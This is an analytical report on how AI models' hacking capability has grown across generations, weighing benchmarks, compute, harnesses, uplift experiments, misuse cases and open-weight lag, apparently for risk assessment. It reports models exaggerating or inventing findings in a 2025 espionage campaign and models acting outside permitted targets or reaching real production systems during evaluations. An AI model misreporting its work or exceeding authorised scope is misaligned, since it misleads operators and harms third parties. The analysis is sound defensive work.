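The results for Mythos Preview are good in absolute terms. Reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source projects that the model had rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. Cloudflare considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Its severity ratings were less reliable. The reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws as high or critical, so the model had overrated roughly three in ten.

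A later Anthropic service had the same weakness. In November, its OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with no official statement of which model had found them. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 pointed to a real problem, but only five counted as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The project had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the difference. Even so, the scanner doesn't save maintainers much work if they have to read 45 long reports to find five minor vulnerabilities.

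None of these figures compares Mythos Preview with an older model on the same code. The lower false-positive rate is a reasonable inference from the partners' accounts, but nobody has measured how much of the reduction is due to the model.

### Old and new models on the same code

A decisive experiment would give an older and a newer model the same code, supporting software and budget. Reviewers would check every report without knowing which model wrote it. Several studies from the second half of 2026 come close to this design in different ways.

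Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used four codebases in which people had already identified 144 real flaws of one common type. This makes it possible to measure how many flaws a model misses, which counts from real software can't show. The models in the table ran with the same basic prompt, except for Mythos:

| Model | Share of known flaws found | Share of reports that were correct | Cost per run |
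|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 23.5% | 80.0% | $18.60 |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.3% | 68.0% | $17.61 |
| Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 71.3% | $5.70 |
| Mythos (different setup) | 13.9% | 80.0% | Not given |

The three Opus models cost about the same to run, so this compares successive generations on a nearly fixed budget. The odds of finding a known flaw rose by a factor of 3.7 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, much more than the factor of 1.6 for the same step on CyScenarioBench. But Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor on both measures, and GLM-5.3 did worse than GLM-5.2. With 144 flaws, chance could explain much of either decline, but not the rise to Opus 5.

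The low score for Mythos is much harder to interpret because Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep also used a different method to match the reports to the known flaws. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three different setups, the share of flaws it found varied by a factor of 6.5, more than the gap between any two models in the table. Mythos may therefore rank below Opus 4.7 only because of the setup.

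*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares 24 model configurations in one fixed setup and counts only flaws that outsiders confirmed. The share of false security reports ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. A version of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest rate, so low rates are not exclusive to the newest closed models.

A model can also have a low false-alarm rate because it reports very little. In Semgrep's test, the small DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest share of correct reports, 88.9%, but found only one in fifteen of the known flaws. A claim that a newer model raises fewer false alarms is therefore of little use unless it also gives the share of flaws the model finds.

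The newest of these tests also leaves models the most room to improve. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had models search the December 2025 versions of 12 Windows components, using the compiled programs rather than the source code. Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities in those components over the following nine months. All the models together found only 58 of these, about a quarter, in the main evaluation. They also found 70 distinct defects that were still present in September 2026.

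## How much of the gain comes from the model rather than the computing spent on it?

OpenAI has published two scores for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The scores are 25.95% and, with a two-hour limit per task, 15.1%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9% under the same limit. Sol is clearly ahead when both models have equal time, but comparing its two-hour score only with GPT-5.5's 25.95% would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had made no progress.

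A score depends on the model, its token budget or time limit, the number of attempts, and the software that lets the model run commands and keep track of its work. Publishers often leave some of this out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark scores, mostly outside security, and found no token budget in 69% of them.

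### A new generation or more computing

The table uses OpenAI's launch figures for three hacking tests to show the effect of changing the model and, for two of the tests, of adding computing. In SEC-Bench Pro, a model must demonstrate flaws in complex software.

| What changed | Test | Scores | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, two hours each | ExploitGym | 15.1% to 24.9% | 1.9 |
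| Two hours to six, both Sol | ExploitGym | 24.9% to 33.7% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SEC-Bench Pro | 45.8% to 71.2% | 2.9 |
| One agent to four in parallel, both Sol | SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% to 74.3% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, similar token budgets | ExploitBench | 47.9% to 73.5% | 3.0 |

On both ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro, the new model helped more than the extra computing did. The two effects are closer on ExploitGym, where the new model accounts for about 60% of the rise from 15.1% to 33.7%, measured on a logarithmic scale of odds, and the four extra hours account for the rest. OpenAI gives no six-hour score for GPT-5.5, so we don't know whether the older model would have gained as much from the extra time. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work rather than hacking, going from one Sol agent to four raised the score slightly more than the change of model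 had.

OpenAI's summary table lists only the two ends of that rise, 15.1% for GPT-5.5 and 33.7% for Sol. The odds ratio between these scores is 2.9, which overstates the gain from the model alone. At equal time, the ratio is 1.9.

Time limits also favour faster models, which can write more in two hours. The ExploitBench comparison mostly avoids this problem because the two models had similar output token budgets, and it shows a larger gain than ExploitGym does.

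### What larger token budgets add

Until late 2025, the token budget made little difference to most results because models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with the models of November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

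The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling. Each further gain of that size requires twice the budget, but AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which most criminals could afford.

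Newer models gain more from a large token budget. McFadyen and colleagues examined AISI's results on 71 CTF tasks for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Success rates tended to rise more for newer models with each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between release order and the size of this rise was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

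The same analysis measures separately which tasks a model can solve and how many tokens it needs to solve them. The researchers estimate that the share of average-difficulty tasks a model could solve in at least two of five runs rose by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest. On solved tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. A newer model can therefore provide some of the apparent benefit of extra computing with fewer tokens.

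Lyptus Research found that the token budget had a particularly large effect. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens. At the study's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, newer models would take about ten months to achieve the same increase. If the same relationship held at other budgets, a model three months behind the trend could catch up by using about 60% more tokens.

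That estimate probably overstates how much the older model gained from the larger budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an anonymous summary of the study, says that the researchers reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so those tasks got a second attempt as well as a larger budget. If attempts were independent and the odds of success halved whenever a task doubled in length, a second attempt with no extra tokens would multiply the horizon by about 2.4, which is most of the measured factor of 3.4. Real attempts aren't independent, so the second attempt explains less of the gain than this, but the larger budget alone was probably worth less than ten months of progress.

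Some security researchers expect computing to become the main limit on attackers. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) argues that we should plan for a near future in which a group's hacking capacity depends on how many tokens it can process over time, and no longer on how many hackers it employs. In his experiment, GPT-5.2 succeeded in writing exploits in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

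This can only be true of tasks the model can do. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before the 100-million-token limit, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. Opus 4.6 was still improving at the token limit, so its average of 16 steps probably understates what it could do with more tokens. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but after completing most of the attack.

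### Ten attempts instead of one

An attacker can also use computing to make more attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

In practice, attempts are correlated because each one uses the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, against the same target. An average success rate of 10% can also come from a mix of easy and impossible tasks. If a model has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others, ten attempts solve only about 45% of them all. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, ten attempts solve no more tasks than a single attempt.

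Repeated attempts can also fail for the same reason, such as a token limit, and raising the limit can then help more than trying again. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of AISI's six longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token limit, but it solved that task on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests the analysis of programs without their source code, show how much this correlation matters. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt. If its attempts were independent, four of them would have solved about 96%, but they solved 68.7%, well below the 88.0% that GPT-6 Astra solved in one attempt.

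Extra attempts help even less when they have to share a fixed budget. McFadyen and colleagues calculated how the success rate changes when ten shorter attempts split the tokens of one long attempt. It rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points on three tests where the model works step by step with tools, compared with 19 and 28 points on two question-answering tests. The analysis did not include hacking tests, but hacking is more like the step-by-step tasks. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on a mathematics test.

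Correlation matters less to an attacker with many different targets. A model that can break into 10% of a thousand companies gets into about a hundred, even if it would fail every time against the others.

### Two checkpoints with one name

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first checkpoint AISI tested. Its odds of success were 3.5 times as high, whereas the odds on CyScenarioBench rose 1.4 times from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

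The true difference between the checkpoints could be much smaller than the measured gap. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* confirms that Anthropic's partners had the newer checkpoint, so AISI's first results, which came from the earlier one, probably understate what those partners could do. Those results are also a poor baseline for Mythos 5, because the comparison would count improvements Anthropic had already made to Mythos Preview as gains from Mythos 5.

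### Does supporting software matter more than a new generation?

Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues argue in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (July 2026) that supporting software has mattered more than new models. They say that in every benchmark they reviewed, adding it made a bigger difference than moving from one model generation to the next.

This claim is based on their reading of earlier research, and they ran no new benchmark tests for it. They cite three collections of CTF tasks (Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and InterCode) and a system called CTFAgent, all dating from 2023 to 2025. The paper doesn't give the two gaps for each benchmark, so readers can't check the comparison from it alone.

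The claim is plausible for those years, because it compares a model that can only answer questions with one that can run tools, read the results and try again. But that change happens only once, and the leading models of late 2026 already have tools in all the main hacking tests, so the claim is of little use for judging the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, reused CTF tasks from an earlier experiment with human volunteers. The volunteers had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, but almost never solved the harder tasks. Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models work on a computer, solved every task in under an hour with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and the whole set cost less than $20. RAND had changed both the model and the software, and the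 AI now did most of the work itself, so the study can't separate the model's effect from the software's.

For current models, comparing different kinds of supporting software is more useful. Much of the evidence comes from programming tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the software, while Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The odds of success with the best setup were about 2.1 times those with the worst for the older model, and about 1.3 times for the newer ones. This suggests that stronger models depend less on their software. *Cochise* (2026) describes a similar trend in research on automated security testing, where simple software with stronger models gradually replaced complex early systems.

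However, other tests show that the choice of software still matters for strong models. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, found that Opus 4.6's scores on Terminal-Bench differed by 20 percentage points or more depending on the software. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on a programming test with one program and 55.4% with another, which multiplies its odds of success by about 1.5. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the software can reverse the ranking of models.

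There is less evidence from hacking. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) kept one small model fixed and varied the software around it. The best single program solved 15 of 33 Cybench tasks, and a combination of programs solved 19. The combination's odds of solving a task were about 1.6 times as high, but the difference is only four tasks, and the combination probably used more computing. The best evidence on a recent frontier model comes from Semgrep's test of finding known flaws, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied by a factor of 6.5 across three setups.

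Macaulay and colleagues' rule therefore doesn't hold in general for late 2026. Switching from one capable setup to another often changes performance about as much as one of the smaller steps between model generations, though a badly suited setup can reduce it by far more.

Software can also hide a real difference between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows that models tie when the software performs all the critical steps. Something similar may have happened in Booz Allen's test, where a cheap addition let weaker models catch up with Claude Mythos.

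### Fair comparisons between old and new models

Because newer models benefit more from large budgets, a low fixed budget can make the gap between generations look too small. Suppose an older model succeeds 20% of the time with 2.5 million tokens and gains 2 points with each doubling, while its successor succeeds 25% of the time and gains 5 points per doubling. With 50 million tokens, they would reach about 29% and 47%, and the gap would grow from 5 points to 18. AISI's CTF results follow this pattern, with a measured trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

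Poor elicitation of the older model, meaning too little effort to get its best performance, can make a successor with better software look like a breakthrough even if the older model could have achieved some of the gain. Opus 4.6, for example, found the OpenBSD flaw only with Vidoc's more thorough workflow. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate security skills but completed none of the CyScenarioBench evaluations. Irregular noted that other setups might be necessary to find the model's upper limit.

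McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at equal budgets across a wide range, which is the right way to measure progress in the models themselves. But an attacker who can't get the newest model can run an older one on a larger budget, so judging a restriction also requires comparing the new model on an ordinary budget with the old one on a large budget. The nearest published comparison for GPT-5.5 and Sol is on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% and Sol scored 24.9% in two hours. OpenAI has revised ExploitGym, so the tasks may not be identical, but the scores suggest that a more favourable setup can offset roughly one generation of progress on that test.

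## Do higher scores mean more help for real attackers?

AI models have made real attacks faster and cheaper, and in one controlled experiment even a small model helped human hackers a great deal. But very little public evidence ties that help to the newest models. Most of the attackers that Anthropic and the British government have described got in through stolen passwords, known flaws or carelessly configured systems, all of which attackers were exploiting long before AI.

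### What a test score leaves out

Most hacking tests measure skills that many attacks don't need. A criminal with a working password doesn't have to find a flaw or write an exploit. Suppose that 90 of every 100 break-ins rely on stolen passwords or well-known flaws, and 10 need a new exploit. A model that tripled attackers' success with new exploits would raise the number of break-ins from 100 to 120. A weaker but cheaper model that let the same criminals attack twice as many companies would raise it to 200. These proportions are made up, but the cheaper model would still add more break-ins as long as most break-ins don't need a new exploit.

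The lack of active defenders on AISI's ranges can also hide differences between models. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, with median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, the older model would finish unnoticed about 11% of the time and the newer one about 45%, a fourfold difference between two models with the same score. This estimate assumes that the risk of detection depends on time. If it depends on the number of suspicious actions instead, finishing sooner helps much less.

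### Tests with active defences

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had AI defenders secure machines and respond in simulated networks while an AI attacker was at work. Depending on the network, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them.

Those ranges don't cover exactly the same networks, so the direct comparisons are more useful. On two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker went from capturing everything to capturing nothing when the researchers used their most effective defence. In a military exercise, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. On a simulated business network, which was harder to protect, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace.

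The researchers also tried a small model in both roles. It was nearly useless as an attacker, but it defended the simpler networks as well as Opus 4.6 did. On the business network it lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Defending a simple network may therefore take much less skill than attacking it, but this doesn't seem to be true of complicated networks.

I would be cautious about applying these results to real companies. Several of the researchers work for the firms that supplied the agents and some of the networks, and one of the defences they tested gave an AI full control of every machine, which few organisations would allow. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The headline results also don't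 show whether a newer attacker would do better than its predecessor against the same defender, which a comparison of generations needs.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, also found an unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. These cases are some evidence that the skills tests measure can carry over to real targets, though the models often didn't need the most advanced ones.

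UK AISI tested several frontier models on a staging copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud environment. In two weeks, its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But the staff directed the models and knew the system, which gave them a big advantage over an outsider.

### How much a model helps people

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured offensive uplift directly in an experiment with 40 participants. The task was penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The researchers paired participants mainly by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to a model.

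Each participant had eight hours and an identical copy of a simulated network. Only the outer part of the network was reachable from outside. The model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the smaller models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running in the program Claude Code. Experts scored the severity of each weakness a participant demonstrated from 1 to 8 points. The researchers also let the model work alone for eight hours.

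| Result | People with the model | People without a model | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13.0 | – |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model scored higher, though the best individual score, 158, came from someone working without one. The odds of reaching the internal network were about ten times as high with the model, but the groups were so small that anything from roughly two to fifty times would fit the data.

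Among the people who reached the internal network, those with the model found weaknesses on an average of 7.8 machines, compared with 8.0 for the three without it. Those three were presumably among the most skilled participants, so the model seems to have helped less skilled people reach a similar level, but it may have done little for experts. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study of software analysis in which the benefit of AI help also varied with the user's expertise, and unreliable answers could cancel that benefit.

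On its own, the model scored higher than the average person using it, but it never got into the internal network, while most of the people using it did. An autonomous test that measured only whether the model got inside would have recorded a failure and missed most of the model's value to an attacker. The model's single run is weak evidence of what it can do alone, but the gap between the two groups of people doesn't depend on that run.

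Participants with the model also behaved more conspicuously. They made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted targets, compared with 8 by participants without it, though four people made most of the 505. In a real attack, each such attempt could expose the intruder.

Neither this experiment nor RAND's study of volunteers and AI agents compares successive generations of models. Yu and colleagues compared using a model with using none, so how much more help people get from, say, Mythos 5 than from Mythos Preview is still a guess.

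Any extra help to attackers would also be difficult to measure. If a new generation of models multiplied people's odds of reaching the internal network by 1.4, as much as Mythos 5 gained on CyScenarioBench, their success rate would rise from 65% to about 72%. Reliably detecting this difference would take around 600 people in each group. A study with 20 per group could easily find no difference, or even find that people did better with the older model.

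### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and human review took two to ten minutes.

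The 80 to 90% figure measures the share of the work done by AI, not the success rate or the uplift. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That large gain in scale wouldn't show that the group broke into anything it couldn't have reached by hand. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools.

Anthropic confirmed only a few successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all its findings.

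A better model would probably have helped this group, because false results used up the human time that automation was supposed to save. But Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the group used or why most of the intrusions failed, so we can't estimate how many more would have succeeded with the next generation.

### Which models did attackers use in 2026?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all the hacking cases, the attackers used Opus, Sonnet or the smaller Haiku models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos.

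The table lists the main cases, along with the 2025 campaign and a more recent warning from the NCSC, reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

| Attackers | Period | Model | Was it the newest? | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | September 2025 | Claude, version not given | Unknown | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions |
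| Russian espionage group | December 2025 to August 2026 | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Unknown, but not Mythos tier | Over 20 targets, mail taken from at least eight organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Same | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Unknown, but not Mythos tier | Several large thefts, one affecting about 200 customers of a software provider |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Same | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Unknown, but not Mythos tier | About 50 targets, access or data from at least three |
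| Russian-speaking criminal | Same | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Unknown, but not Mythos tier | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| French-speaking hacktivist working alone | Spring 2026 | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Unknown, but not Mythos tier | Internal access at 14 or more of 42 targets |
| Various attackers, reported by the NCSC | Since September 2026 | Cheap open models, or models bought through illegal resellers | Unknown | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks |

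The model column doesn't show how each model ranked at the time. An attacker using Opus in February may have had the best model Anthropic offered, but in July Opus was a tier below the top. Anthropic doesn't give versions or dates for most of the cases, so nobody outside the company can say which attackers had the newest model when they used it.

The absence of Fable from these cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so it existed for less than three of the nine months. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models worldwide that month, after a US export-control order. Fable's filters pass most requests for exploits to an older Opus model, so attackers had little reason to prefer it. Some attackers may also have used it without Anthropic noticing.

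*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed an earlier and larger sample of malicious hacking on Claude, from March 2025 to March 2026. Of the 832 banned accounts in the sample, 67.3% used AI for attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample shows what attackers wanted from models that year, but it can't show whether a stronger model would have helped them more, because it ends just before Mythos Preview came out.

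### Does the model hold attackers back?

Anthropic's September cases suggest that higher scores mean little or no extra help for most attackers. The company says that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. AI made them faster and cheaper to carry out. Some break-ins took two or three hours, and single operators handled dozens of victims at once. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

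Test scores have risen faster than attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC finding from March 2026 that, in a simulated attack on a company, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November experts still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

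Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The statements don't necessarily conflict, because attackers can switch to AI without carrying out more attacks overall, and many incidents are discovered late. The timing is poor evidence that Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra caused the rise, although both came out in September, when it began. The NCSC instead points to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It says that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the activity is noisy and fairly easy to detect.

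Resold access complicates this, since a reseller might be offering a leading closed model or might be lying about which model it offers. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, so some attackers may not know which model they are using.

Some evidence points the other way. The Russian-speaking criminal in the table tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a pre-release Claude model, and all failed. He evidently thought a newer model was worth considerable effort, though he may have overestimated it or wanted to resell the access.

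The Chinese-speaking espionage group is a better example of attackers who could benefit from a more skilled model. It ran an automated search for unknown flaws and confirmed several in a major security product. A model better at finding flaws and writing exploits would probably have helped it find more. But Anthropic says the group's hands-on intrusions came either from its automated exploitation work or from weak and stolen credentials and exposed systems, so the group relied only partly on new flaws.

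Failed attacks would be the best evidence on this question, because a stronger model could have changed their outcome. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A Mythos-tier model could have helped him with the rest if he was stopped by sound defences that it could overcome, but not if he lost interest or ran out of time. Anthropic doesn't explain what happened at those targets.

Legitimate testers offer a rough comparison with attackers. Yu and colleagues also surveyed people with penetration-testing experience and asked the 159 who used AI what kept them from using it more. The most common answer was limits on resources and services, at 47.8%, compared with 36.5% for the models' capability and reliability. Criminals can get around some resource and service limits by stealing access, as the hacktivist did for a month, so a model's ability may matter relatively more to them.

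All of this evidence also overstates how important closed models are to attackers. A developer can see misuse of its own service but has no record of what people do with a downloaded model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can observe only Claude, and it chose its 2026 cases because they were unusually notable or novel. An attacker who moved to an open-weight model after a ban would disappear from its data. The NCSC learns about attacks from the victims' side, so it can notice such attackers, but a victim often can't tell which model was used.

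## How long until the same capability can be had without restrictions?

An attacker who can't get the newest closed model, or who has been banned by its developer, can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated the wait at four to seven months. An open model then came close to Mythos Preview at exploit development in just under five months, though open models were probably further behind at attacking whole networks.

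### Counting the months

AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that scores about the same as a new open-weight model, then counting the months between their release dates. For its July analysis, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. It also ran the models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
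|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, which agrees with CAISI's cyber rating of the model. The closest closed models stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million.

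The range of four to seven months applies only to the best open model. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network range The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading hacking model. AISI considers results on ranges weaker evidence than results on short tasks because it has far fewer ranges. In *Import AI 465*, Clark takes the larger gap on ranges as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones.

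AISI's internal tests measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, is consistent with that. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench, while Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, scored 66.7% and 46.9%.

If progress speeds up, open models can trail closed ones by fewer months and still be as far behind in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. At AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every eight months, the older lag of 6 to 10 months meant tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long, so the gap in ability stayed about the same if progress really sped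 up that much. If the faster pace already applied in 2025, the older lag meant tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long, and the gap has shrunk.

### The price of a run

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have been different.

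An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra runs would help a lot against many easy targets, where the weaker model is good enough, but they wouldn't help much on The Last Ones if V4 Pro kept getting stuck at the same step.

According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), Anthropic says that a lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable exploit for the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That is the cost of one successful attempt, and the average cost per success would be higher if other attempts failed.

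The weights are free to download, but few people own a computer that can run them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, in a version that stores each parameter in one byte. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it would need 320 gigabytes of memory in that format, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need 2,800. Most attackers would have to rent hardware or pay a hosting company, which might notice what they were doing.

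### Kimi K3 in July 2026

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The table combines their results with the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
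| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3's odds on ExploitBench were about 1.5 times GLM-5.2's, but the leading US models' odds were almost seven times Kimi K3's.

These results are compatible with a lag of four to seven months. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged one step more than Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.5, which was three months older and had scored 40.7% in CAISI's tests earlier in July. Kimi K3 also completed all of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, but this is weaker evidence because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

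CAISI bases its overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone, and scores on that test vary between evaluations. CAISI reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and the joint assessment reported 24.4% for the same model two weeks later.

The institutes may have underestimated Kimi K3. They ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI had also said that its setup probably underestimated GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A determined attacker might make that effort.

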